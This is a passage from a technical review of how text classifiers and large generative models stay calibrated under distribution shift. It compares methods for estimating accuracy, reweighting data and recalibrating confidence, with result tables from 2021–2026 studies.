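| BERT-base and the smallest BERT, tweets | 87.4% and 86.0% accuracy | 0.076 and 0.089 |
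| Four-layer BERT (4 × 512) with label smoothing and eight-layer BERT without, MNLI | 63.9% and 63.1% accuracy | 0.068 and 0.154 |
| KEP with and without DIRECTOR, grammar | 20.1 and 20.4 (correlation × 100) | 0.157 and 0.260 |

Larger models were only slightly better calibrated on the tweets. Label smoothing more than halved the calibration error compared with an ordinary model of the same accuracy. It also raised accuracy on MNLI by 1.5 to 8.8 points, so a before-and-after comparison would mix the gain in calibration with the gain in accuracy.

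*Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration* introduced DIRECTOR, the method in the last row, in 2026. DIRECTOR can start from KEP, an earlier method that replaces attention in some layers with a Gaussian process, which returns a mean and a variance for each output instead of a single value. DIRECTOR trains one small transformer block to reproduce the mean and spread of each layer in turn, then applies this block repeatedly. At every step it samples the next vectors from the predicted distribution, so uncertainty in an early layer carries through to the answer.

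The test used CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. A second set of sentences, with unfamiliar constructions, served as the shifted data. The models were small five-layer transformers. Performance is the Matthews correlation coefficient multiplied by 100, so guessing scores 0 and perfect labels score 100.

| Model | Performance, original → new | ECE, original → new |
|---|---|---|
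| Plain transformer | 29.9 → 18.4 | 0.264 → 0.320 |
| The same with DIRECTOR | 31.9 → 23.1 | 0.239 → 0.287 |
| KEP in the last layer | 30.9 → 19.4 | 0.250 → 0.303 |
| The same with DIRECTOR | 31.8 → 22.1 | 0.138 → 0.175 |
| KEP in all five layers | 29.3 → 21.1 | 0.190 → 0.233 |
| The same with DIRECTOR | 32.1 → 20.2 | 0.129 → 0.175 |

DIRECTOR lowered ECE on the new sentences in every pair, but most of that advantage already existed on the original sentences. Moving to the new sentences raised ECE by 0.04 to 0.06 in all six models, whether or not they used DIRECTOR. The method therefore improved calibration in general but did little to reduce the effect of the shift. In the pair with nearly equal performance, which used KEP in the last two layers, the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 63.6% both with and without DIRECTOR.

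These differences are uncertain, since ECE varied by as much as 0.075 between the five runs of a model. The models are also far weaker than a fine-tuned BERT, which had an ECE of 0.043 on its original CoLA data in Dan and Roth's tests. The researchers also applied DIRECTOR to the last three blocks of Qwen-2.5, a pretrained generative model with 494 million weights. Its ECE on film reviews fell only from 0.059 to 0.055, and the researchers did not test it on shifted text.

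## Can the damage be estimated or repaired without new labels?

Unlabelled texts can show that the inputs have changed, but not whether the right labels for those inputs have changed too. Every method that estimates accuracy or repairs confidence without new labels must therefore assume something about how texts and labels are related. In the main test on BERT-style models, the best estimates of accuracy on shifted reviews were off by almost 4 percentage points on average. About 75 labelled texts would give an equally accurate estimate without any such assumption.

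### Two worlds with the same texts

Suppose a film-review classifier receives 1,000 restaurant reviews. In 300 of them, the writer calls the restaurant "completely unpredictable", and the classifier labels these reviews positive with 90% confidence. Most of these writers could mean it as praise, as film reviewers do (world A), or as a complaint (world B).

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers among the 300 "unpredictable" reviews | 270 | 30 |
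| Right answers among the other 700 | 630 | 630 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 66% |

The texts are the same in both worlds, so the encoder's vectors, the confidences, the disagreement within an ensemble and the distances from the training data are the same. A method that uses only these must give the same estimate in both worlds. Even the midpoint, 78%, is off by 12 points in each, and collecting more unlabelled reviews doesn't help.

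Afrin and Shihab prove a general version in their September 2026 audit of language models that grade other models' answers. In their construction, all new inputs are identical, and the label is positive 25% of the time in one scenario and 75% in the other. Any probability a method returns without new labels is wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of the two scenarios.

Without new labels, a method can estimate or repair the damage only by assuming that some possible shifts have not occurred. Corrections for label shift assume that each class still contains the same kinds of text, and entropy-based temperature scaling for noisy text assumes that rising entropy means the model is overconfident.

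### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The simplest estimate of a model's accuracy on new texts is its average confidence on them. This estimate is accurate only if overconfidence and underconfidence still cancel out on those texts.

Difference of confidences (DoC), which Guillory and colleagues proposed in 2021, accounts for miscalibration that existed before the shift. Suppose a model has 90% accuracy and 94% average confidence on labelled held-out data, and 85% average confidence on the new texts. Using average confidence alone as the estimate would give 85% accuracy. The simplest form of DoC subtracts the 9-point drop in confidence from the known accuracy and predicts 81%. The full method fits a regression on many practice samples to learn how much accuracy usually falls when confidence drops by a given amount.

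DoC assumes that the relationship between lost confidence and lost accuracy is the same on the new shift as on the practice samples. BERT's results on misspelt tweets suggest that this relationship can change even within one kind of shift. If BERT's mean confidence was at the upper limit given earlier, accuracy fell by 5.6 points for each point of confidence lost between clean text and 10% typos, by 1.8 points between 20% and 30% typos, and by 0.75 points between 40% and 50%. At those ratios, a regression fitted on heavy noise would miss most of the accuracy drop caused by light noise.

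Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022, counts texts instead of averaging their confidence:

1. Measure accuracy on labelled held-out data, say 90%.
2. Find the confidence that 90% of these texts exceed, and use it as the threshold.
3. Count how many new texts exceed the threshold. If 74% do, predict an accuracy of 74%.

ATC sets the threshold so that, in the held-out data, as many wrong answers fall above it as right answers fall below it. It assumes that the two counts stay equal on the new texts, so its accuracy estimate can be correct even if some answers above the threshold are wrong. The table shows a case where this assumption holds and another where it fails, with 1,000 texts in each column.

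| | Original data | New texts, balance holds | New texts, balance fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts above the threshold | 900 | 740 | 740 |
| Wrong answers above it | 40 | 100 | 148 |
| Right answers below it | 40 | 100 | 78 |
| True accuracy | 90% | 74% | 67% |
| ATC's estimate | 90% | 74% | 74% |

ATC overestimates accuracy when a shift causes many confident errors, as it did for the paraphrase model on tweets. It doesn't need calibrated probabilities, however. In a two-class task, temperature scaling moves the threshold and the confidences together, so the estimate stays the same. The threshold is also imprecise for very accurate models. At 98% accuracy on 500 held-out texts, it depends on only the ten least confident texts.

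### How close the estimates came on reviews

Moreo tested these methods in 2025 on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. Each model learned to classify reviews as positive or negative from one of three datasets (IMDb, Yelp or Rotten Tomatoes, which contains short reviews by professional critics). Each test set mixed reviews from the training dataset with reviews from one of the other two, for a total of 250. The share from the other dataset rose from 0% to 100% in 100 steps. Both labels were equally common in all three datasets, so the class proportions stayed roughly constant.

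The table shows absolute errors in percentage points, averaged over the three models and both new sources. The average-confidence column shows a method that Moreo adapted from estimating class proportions. With two classes, this method amounts to average confidence. LEAP assumes label shift and solves a system of linear equations for the number of texts in each combination of true and predicted label.

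| Training data | Assume accuracy is unchanged | Average confidence | DoC | ATC | LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 2.5 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Yelp | 8.4 | 3.8 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| All three | 5.0 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

The estimates helped most where the shift did the most damage. For models trained on Yelp, ATC cut the error from 8.4 points to 4.6. For models trained on Rotten Tomatoes, assuming no change worked best. Its error of 2.5 points is not far above the 1.8 points that sampling chance alone produces on average with 250 reviews at 85% accuracy. A user without labels can't tell which situation applies.

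The error of average confidence depended heavily on the model, averaging 6.4 points for BERT and 2.8 for RoBERTa. The average errors of DoC and ATC stayed between 3.5 and 4.0 points for every model, probably because both methods use labelled held-out data to correct for a model's existing miscalibration. Moreo found no significant difference between the three methods across all the tests, and no method compensated for the strongest shifts.

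Moreo also tested label shift, but only on ten tabular datasets with older kinds of classifier. LEAP did best, as its assumption would suggest, and DoC came close behind. DoC's practice samples in this test had deliberately varied class proportions, which gave it some advantage. For the reviews, Moreo could only draw these samples at random from the unshifted data.

The study also proves that in two-class tasks, a perfect solution to any one of three problems (predicting accuracy, calibrating probabilities and estimating class proportions) yields perfect solutions to the other two. For example, suppose a model labels 600 reviews positive and 400 negative, and a perfect accuracy predictor gives the model's accuracy as 80% on the first group and 90% on the second. The number of truly positive reviews must then be 0.8 × 600 + 0.1 × 400 = 520. The impossibility argument therefore applies to all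 three problems.

### Reweighting the labelled data

Under covariate shift, a user can reuse the old labels by giving more weight to the old texts that resemble the new ones:

average loss on new texts = average over old texts of w(x) × loss(x), with w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

Afrin and Shihab restate the proof that this is exact under two conditions. P(Y | X) must be the same in both sets, and every kind of text in the new set must also occur in the old one. A user can then fit a temperature or any other correction by minimizing the weighted loss, as if the new texts had labels.

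Suppose 10% of the old texts are misspelt and 60% of the new ones are. Misspelt old texts get a weight of 0.6/0.1 = 6, and clean ones get a weight of 0.4/0.9 = 0.44. If the classifier is right on 95% of clean texts and 65% of misspelt ones, its accuracy on the old data is 92% without the weights and 77% with them. The weighted figure equals its accuracy on the new texts.

Large weights make the result depend on few examples. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². In the example, 1,000 labelled texts would have an effective sample size of about 265. If only 1% of the old texts were misspelt, the ten misspelt texts would each have a weight of 60, and the effective sample size would drop to 28. If none were misspelt, reweighting could not make up for the missing examples.

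The weights for real texts are unknown, so users usually train a classifier to tell old texts from new ones and calculate the weights from its probabilities. If its training data contains equal numbers of both, an old text to which it assigns a 99% probability of being new gets a weight of 0.99/0.01 = 99.

Moreo compared two recalibration methods based on such weights, CPCS and TransCal, with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the original data and ignores the shift. Both ranked behind Platt scaling on average over the review tests, but they did consistently better when models moved from Yelp to film reviews, where Platt scaling did worst. DoC gave the best recalibration overall. It estimated accuracy on the new texts in each of six ranges of predicted probability and converted these estimates into new probabilities. Under label shift on the tabular data, expectation maximisation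 with bias-corrected temperature scaling ranked first.

### Why reweighting failed on the graders' scores

Afrin and Shihab studied why reweighting sometimes doesn't help. In their main test, eight generative models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters graded short answers in eight domains, such as mathematics, reading comprehension and computer code. For each answer, the model wrote the probability that it was right. They fitted a Platt correction on 24 graded answers from one domain and applied it to another, for 448 combinations of model, old domain and new domain.

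Reweighting did not change the average Brier score, which was 0.362 with and without it. A coding error is unlikely to be the reason, because the same procedure lowered the score from 0.324 to 0.256 on an artificial shift where reweighting had to help, as much as the true weights did.

The researchers attribute the failure on real text to a lack of overlap. A classifier using word frequencies could usually separate the questions of two domains perfectly. Yet the weights came out nearly equal rather than extremely large, with a typical effective sample size of 23.9 out of 24, probably because all the old questions looked about equally unlike the new ones. An effective sample size close to the full number of texts can therefore mean either that the two sets are alike or that they have nothing in common.

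This overlap problem probably affects encoders too, since word counts could also separate most of the dataset pairs in the earlier comparison of background and semantic shifts. Afrin and Shihab tested only word frequencies, and a representation based on meaning might show more overlap.

### Differences that the model's vectors don't show

Even with good overlap, reweighting corrects only for differences the chosen representation captures. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, distinguish two kinds of missing information. Some is outside the text, such as who wrote or labelled it. The rest is in the text, but the model loses it when converting the text into a vector.

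One study tested GPT-4.1 on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and on two altered versions. One version changed surface details such as the numbers, and the other changed the logic needed for a solution. The study estimated GPT-4.1's performance on the altered problems by combining weights with a predicted loss for each text. The estimates were too optimistic for both versions, and more so when the logic had changed. When the weights for that version were computed from BERT or RoBERTa vectors, the original and altered problems seemed to overlap almost perfectly, so the vectors evidently did not capture the change in logic.

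Lin and colleagues also derive a limit on the error caused by missing variables:

error of the estimate ≤ ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

The data determine σ, which measures how badly the available information predicts the loss, and ν, the square root of the average squared weight. The other three depend on the missing variables. C_Y measures how well they explain the loss, C_D measures how much they affect the weights, and ρ reflects how closely these two effects are related. In the typo example, ν is 1.94, so if σ is 0.4 and the user assumes ρ × C_Y × C_D is 0.1, the estimated error rate could be off by up to 7.8 percentage points.

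The limit assumes that including the missing variables would make P(Y | X) stable and the overlap complete. The user must also guess how strong these variables are, for example by hiding known features and measuring the effect. When Lin and colleagues trained simple hate-speech classifiers on Reddit comments and tested them on the social network Gab, allowing for missing variables improved performance, but assuming they were too strong made it worse.

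### Matching accuracy at each confidence level

Reweighting tries to match the whole distribution of inputs, which is more than calibration requires. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) prove in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that calibration carries over under covariate shift if and only if, at each confidence level, the model's average chance of being right is the same on the old and new inputs. This can hold even when the inputs themselves are completely different.

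The earlier classifier that gave clean and misspelt texts the same confidence fails this condition whenever their proportions change. The proposed training loss penalises any difference between the old and new averages. Dong and colleagues avoid needing new labels by using an additional classifier on the same network to estimate the chance that each prediction is correct.

That classifier learned from the old labels, so its estimates for unfamiliar inputs can be wrong in the same way as the original confidences. The experiments used simulated data and images, not text. In the hardest test of one small network, where the inputs changed to photographs of house numbers, the method reduced ECE from 61.9% to 21.5%. Training with labels from the new domain reduced it to 1.0%. Without those labels, a user could not have known that the probabilities were still badly calibrated.

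### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. To set the threshold for 90% with 999 labelled held-out texts, the user sorts the probabilities the classifier gave to the correct labels and takes the 100th lowest. For a new text, the set contains every label with at least that probability. If the threshold is 10%, a review with probabilities of 86.7% for positive, 11.7% for mixed and 1.6% for negative gets the set "positive or mixed".

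The guarantee holds for any classifier, even a badly calibrated one, provided that the new text comes from the same distribution as the held-out texts. It is an average over all texts, so it can fail when the proportions of different kinds of text change, even if nothing else does. Suppose the sets contain the right label for 95% of clean texts and 75% of misspelt ones. Coverage is 90% if three quarters of the texts are clean, but 80% if only one quarter are.

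Weighting the held-out texts restores the coverage guarantee under covariate shift if the weights are correct and the held-out distribution fully covers the new one. Weights based on the class proportions do the same under label shift. If the weights are estimated, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the estimates. Nothing can restore it for texts from an unseen class, because no prediction set contains the right label. Larger sets can still be a sign of a shift, but when the model is confidently wrong, the set is small and leaves out the right label.

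### A contrast from images

Studies of image classifiers have tested more repairs at more severities than studies of text, but their numbers may not apply to text. *Beyond Overconfidence* fitted temperatures on clean images and applied them to increasingly damaged ones. Compared with no correction, this scaling raised the ECE of EVA, a recent image model, by 0.018 at the fourth of five severity levels and by 0.034 at the fifth. Such harm is expected when a model is underconfident on clean data, as the study found recent models to be. Corrections still helped two older models, ResNet and ViT, on photographs collected separately from the training data.

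Specialised methods don't reliably avoid this problem. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, compared repairs on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as a change of hospital scanner. Methods designed for shifted data did not necessarily beat simpler ones. Adding a few images unrelated to the task to the calibration data made corrections more robust, but improving calibration under shift often worsened it on the original data. *Beyond Accuracy* found the same trade-off on satellite images. Replacing the usual final classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images.

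### What a small set of labels buys

Labels from the new domain remove the need to assume that P(Y | X) is fixed. In the two-worlds example, an accuracy estimate from 50 randomly chosen labelled reviews would have a standard error of 4 points in world A and 7 in world B, small enough to tell 90% from 66% in most samples. If the model's true accuracy is 80%, an estimate from 75 labels would be off by 3.7 points on average, the same as DoC's average error in Moreo's review tests.

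Afrin and Shihab tested how well even fewer labels can correct the graders' calibration. The table gives the average change in the Brier score from the uncorrected average of 0.414, and the share of the 448 transfers in which the correction did harm.

| Correction | Labels from the new domain | Change in Brier score | Did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling from one other domain | 0 | −0.052 | 34% |
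| The same, reweighted | 0 | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling, then correction for label shift | 0 | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature from one other domain | 0 | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature from all seven other domains | 0 | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature from the new domain | 16 | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling from the new domain | 16 | −0.136 | 12% |

A temperature fitted on 16 new labels did best on both measures, but its lead over a temperature fitted on other domains was small and well within the uncertainty. Choosing temperature scaling over Platt scaling mattered more than having new labels. Platt scaling also fits a constant, which probably carries the old domain's accuracy over to the new one. New labels mattered more for four stronger graders with 7 to 9 billion weights, which started with better scores. For these graders, Platt scaling fitted on another domain did harm in 55% of transfers,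 while Platt scaling fitted on 16 new labels lowered the Brier score by 0.118.

Sixteen labels will often be too few to fit a temperature for an accurate encoder. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, a sample of 16 has a 19% chance of containing no errors, and a temperature fitted to such a sample is useless. At 95% accuracy, the chance is 44%. Even a rough correction helped the graders because they were far worse calibrated than most fine-tuned encoders, with an average ECE of 0.39.

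Proving that an old correction has failed takes far more labels than fitting a new one. Afrin and Shihab's test relies on the calibration error being at least as large as the signed gap. Allowing for chance weakens the test so much that it detected no harmful transfers with 256 labels per domain and only 13% with 1,024.

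## Do the same patterns hold in large generative models?

The same patterns mostly hold in large generative models, as far as researchers have tested them. These models also tend to be more overconfident on harder or less familiar questions, and a confidence correction fitted on one kind of question often fails on another. On some tasks, their confidence is still usually higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, even when its values have become unreliable.

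A shift also means something different for these models. For an encoder, it means a change from the fine-tuning data, which the tester can inspect. A generative model has learned from a huge, mostly undisclosed collection of text, so outsiders can't tell whether a trivia question is new to it. They do know which questions they used to fine-tune the model, train its stated confidence or fit a correction, and "shift" usually means testing on different questions from those. A correction can fail on the new questions even if the model has seen plenty of similar text.

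### Three kinds of confidence

Suppose that someone asks a model in what year the Suez Canal opened, and it answers "1869".

The first kind of confidence is the token probability. If the model writes the answer as two tokens, "18" and "69", with probabilities of 90% and 64%, the whole answer has a probability of 58%, the product of the two. This product tends to shrink as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which is 76% here. In a multiple-choice test, they can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D, and the model works much like an encoder with four classes.

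The model can also state its confidence in words, such as "I am 90% sure". *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) points out that the right percentage depends on when the model gives it. If the model solves a problem in six of ten attempts, it should say 60% before it starts reasoning. After reasoning, it should ideally give a figure close to 100% for the six right answers and close to 0% for the four wrong ones.

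The third kind of confidence is agreement among repeated answers. If the model answers the question ten times and gives 1869 in seven of them, its confidence is 70%. This requires deciding whether "1869" and "November 1869" count as the same answer. Agreement can also be high when the model is wrong, for example if it answers 1859 all ten times.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) compared all three on mathematics and factual questions, using nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Average ECE was 0.197 for token probabilities, 0.268 for stated percentages and 0.090 for agreement. Agreement was also best at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.84 compared with 0.66 and 0.64 for the other two. But it required 100 extra answers per question.

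### Overconfidence on harder and less familiar questions

In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran the test most like the encoder experiments. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on simple multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Easy). They tested it on harder science questions (ARC-Challenge), another science set (SciQ) and everyday reasoning questions (CommonsenseQA). For two of these test sets, they also fine-tuned a model on questions from the set itself.

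| Test questions | Accuracy, trained on ARC-Easy | ECE, trained on ARC-Easy | Accuracy, trained on the same set | ECE, trained on the same set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 92.8% | 0.065 | 92.8% | 0.065 |
| SciQ | 92.4% | 0.067 | 93.4% | 0.064 |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.8% | 0.183 | 81.3% | 0.172 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.1% | 0.254 | – | – |

On ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, ECE rose about 90% as much as accuracy fell, which is close to the ratio for BERT at the first level of typos. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence was 99.4% on ARC-Easy and still 97.5% on CommonsenseQA.

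However, about nine tenths of the increase on ARC-Challenge comes from its harder questions rather than the distribution shift, since a model fine-tuned on ARC-Challenge itself had almost the same ECE there. Calderon and colleagues made the same distinction for accuracy. ECE was even higher on CommonsenseQA, but the cause is unclear without a model trained on that set.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) showed that difficulty alone can produce overconfidence. Their preregistered test covered 11 commercial and open models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. They gave each model a person's sex and minimum age, and asked it to guess the age at death and state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables gave the true probability for each guess. On the hardest version, within one year, the models stated an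 average probability of 34.2%, but the true figure was 9.6%. The models were underconfident on the easy versions.

When the best achievable chance of success fell by 10 percentage points, overconfidence grew by an average of 7.3 points in six chat models but by only 1.7 in five models trained to reason before answering. In Claude Haiku 3, the oldest of the commercial models, it grew by 10 points, so the model's stated confidence barely changed with difficulty. This evidence is stronger than most in this area because the researchers were not promoting a fix of their own. But the wording of each question makes its difficulty obvious, and a model may have no such clue when the subject is unfamiliar.

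*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) also found similar overconfidence on factual questions in three confidence scores: token probabilities, stated percentages, and the probability that the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true.

### Corrections fitted on other questions

A temperature fitted on a different kind of question can fail to improve a generative model's calibration. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four models tuned on human preferences between answers. Such tuning may harm calibration, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026). Jin and colleagues fitted one temperature on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, and another on multiple-choice exam questions. They tested both on exam questions. The last column gives the ECE of CALM, their own method, trained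 on Alpaca.

| Model | No correction | Temperature from general instructions | Temperature from exam questions | CALM, trained on general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 | 0.088 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 | 0.082 |
| Average | 0.171 | 0.170 | 0.042 | 0.078 |

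On average, the temperature fitted on general instructions made no difference to the error, while the one fitted on exam questions removed three quarters of it. Temperatures transferred better than this for encoders under some shifts, such as those to MNLI and between emotion datasets, and for the graders that Afrin and Shihab tested.

CALM changes the model's weights. An inner step trains the model to give the right answers. An outer step adjusts a separate scale and offset for each token in the vocabulary so that the predictions on held-out texts become less concentrated. Its average ECE of 0.078 looks good, but this figure is self-reported, and Jin and colleagues warn that results for Llama and Mistral varied a lot between runs. Mistral's accuracy also fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. Oddly, CALM left both models much worse calibrated when it trained on exam questions (ECE 0.175 and 0.253), so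 closeness to the test data doesn't explain its success.

Jin and colleagues also trained models on one set of factual questions (PopQA) and tested them on another (TriviaQA). They measured confidence by agreement. The untreated models had an average calibration error of 0.085. CALM lowered it to 0.067, but the three other training methods raised it, and label smoothing raised it to 0.646.

Zollo and colleagues tried to calibrate confidence without labels. Their method, BASC, asks the model each calibration question twice and records only whether the two answers agree. Pooling many pairs shows how often answers with a given score agree. If 200 answers have token probabilities near 90% and 130 of them match a second answer, BASC lowers their confidence to 65%. A fuller version first trains a small predictor to estimate agreement from the model's internal vectors. After calibration, both versions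 need only one answer per question.

The table compares ECE when the calibration questions came from the test dataset with ECE when they came from another dataset of the same type. None of the BASC experiments calibrated on mathematics questions and tested on factual ones, or the reverse.

| Confidence | Mathematics, same dataset | Mathematics, other dataset | Factual questions, same dataset | Factual questions, other dataset |
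|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probability | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| BASC on token probabilities | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| BASC with a trained predictor | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |
| Agreement of 100 answers | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 |

Changing the calibration data does not affect the raw probabilities or the agreement of 100 answers, because neither involves fitting. BASC loses much of its advantage. In mathematics, the version based on token probabilities becomes worse than no correction, and the version with a trained predictor keeps only a small lead. It keeps more of its gain on factual questions. It also did well across languages, with an ECE of 0.076 compared with 0.135 for token probabilities. These figures are averages over eight shifts between language groups, such as Romance and other languages, on translated versions of the same kind of mathematics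 problem.

BASC's theoretical guarantee covers only the match between confidence and agreement, and only for questions like those used for calibration. If a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answers in a new subject, BASC cannot detect the errors.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) predicts confidence from a model's internal vectors. The predictor worked on datasets that needed similar reasoning, but its gains were highly inconsistent between factual recall, logic and mathematics. This negative result deserves extra weight because the researchers had reason to hope for consistent gains.

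### Stated confidence trained on mathematics

Finlay and colleagues at Cohere trained models directly on the confidence they state. Their method, CALIBER, has a model state one percentage before reasoning and another after answering. Each percentage, written as a fraction p, earns a reward of 1 − (p − t)². For the percentage stated before reasoning, the target t is the share of the model's attempts at that problem that succeed. For the one stated after answering, t is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model also earns a reward for right answers, so that it doesn't gain by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

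They trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion weights, on 30,000 mathematics problems. The new tests were GPQA (198 hard science questions), TriviaQA (1,000 trivia questions) and SimpleQA (4,326 short factual questions). The models got only about 5% of the SimpleQA questions right. Each cell gives ECE, then the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
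|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before calibration training | 0.208 / 0.644 | 0.419 / 0.584 | 0.276 / 0.763 | 0.720 / 0.592 |
| 7B with CALIBER | 0.028 / 0.806 | 0.093 / 0.585 | 0.082 / 0.809 | 0.296 / 0.669 |
| 30B, before calibration training | 0.137 / 0.609 | 0.248 / 0.626 | 0.298 / 0.597 | 0.887 / 0.583 |
| 30B with CALIBER | 0.022 / 0.797 | 0.025 / 0.731 | 0.111 / 0.857 | 0.399 / 0.673 |

The comparison between CALIBER and competing methods is the least reliable part of the study, because Finlay and colleagues rebuilt several of them in simplified form. Even so, one competing method had a lower ECE than CALIBER on SimpleQA with the larger model. The effect of moving from mathematics to the new tests is more trustworthy, since ECE rose in all 42 combinations of seven training methods, two models and three tests. In the worst case, a 30B model rewarded only for right answers got 5% of SimpleQA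 right and had an ECE of 0.942, which is possible only if it stated close to 99% confidence on nearly every question.

Calibration training on mathematics still reduced CALIBER's ECE on the new tests, to between a tenth and a half of its value before training. The improvement therefore transferred in part, as it did with label smoothing for BERT.

Results on mathematics again predicted results elsewhere poorly. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets of the two percentages, the 7B model's ECE hardly changed on mathematics (0.024 instead of 0.028) but was higher on SimpleQA (0.529 instead of 0.296).

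### Ranking and calibration

CALIBER's two models ranked their answers at least as well on TriviaQA as on mathematics, although their ECE was three to five times as high. On GPQA, the larger model kept its low ECE, but its AUROC fell from 0.797 to 0.731. Across both models and all seven kinds of training, AUROC was higher on TriviaQA than on mathematics in 10 of 14 cases and lower on GPQA in 11 of 14. Ranking therefore doesn't reliably hold up better than calibration under shift, and Afrin and Shihab likewise found that the two change independently in graders. The questions may explain part of the difference between the datasets. TriviaQA probably mixes questions that the model can clearly answer with questions that it clearly can't, while every GPQA question is hard.

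Encoders gave a similarly mixed picture, since BERT's ranking held up within question-answering datasets but not on Danish tweets.

### Graded shifts in program code

An older study by Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), *Uncertainty Awareness of Large Language Models Under Code Distribution Shifts*, most closely matches the graded encoder tests. They fine-tuned CodeLlama-7B on Java code for two tasks, filling in a missing token and naming a function from its body. They tested it on later releases of the same projects, on other projects and on code by other programmers, with three levels of each shift. They ordered the levels by the KL divergence between token frequencies, which is 0 when every token makes up the same share of both sets of code.

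| Shift | KL divergence at the three levels | F1, missing token (original, then three levels) | F1, function name (original, then three levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.15, 0.26, 0.32 | 71.9, 71.8, 69.3, 67.5 | 48.0, 47.8, 47.0, 46.9 |
| Project | 1.54, 1.85, 1.99 | 68.1, 65.8, 65.5, 64.8 | 53.6, 52.9, 48.6, 46.8 |
| Author | 0.12, 0.35, 0.66 | 73.7, 73.0, 72.8, 71.4 | 50.9, 49.3, 48.1, 44.5 |

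F1 fell at every step, but the divergence can't be used to compare how much the three shifts lower F1. Changing the project altered token frequencies six times as much as the passage of time did, yet F1 on missing tokens fell less (3.3 points against 4.4). The drop also depended on the task, since a new author lowered F1 much more for function names than for missing tokens. CodeLlama came out in 2023, after the latest of these releases, so its pretraining data may well have included the "new" code, and the shift is only relative to the fine-tuning data.

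Li and colleagues also measured how well uncertainty separated wrong answers from right ones at each level of shift, which the encoder studies had not done for a graded shift. The separation generally weakened as the shift grew. Temperature scaling was among the best methods for lowering ECE, but its error detection deteriorated under stronger shifts. An ensemble of five models lowered ECE only slightly, but its error detection deteriorated less. It took 50 times as much computing time as a single model. Xiao and colleagues had also found that ensembles of encoders lowered ECE less than temperature scaling did.

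The 2026 transfer experiments didn't increase the severity of the shift step by step for text. Xie and colleagues did so only for images, and Jin and colleagues compared only similar and dissimilar data. The text tasks, which cover science questions, trivia and everyday reasoning, differ in subject, difficulty and format all at once. These experiments therefore can't show how different the data can become before a correction stops helping, nor can they isolate a change in the mix of labels, as Iqbal and colleagues did for DeBERTa. The code study has graded levels of shift, but the strongest lowered F1 by less than 7 points. BERT's ECE on misspelt tweets began to dip only after accuracy had fallen by more than 50 points, so the shifts in the code study were too mild to show whether ECE also dips in a generative model.
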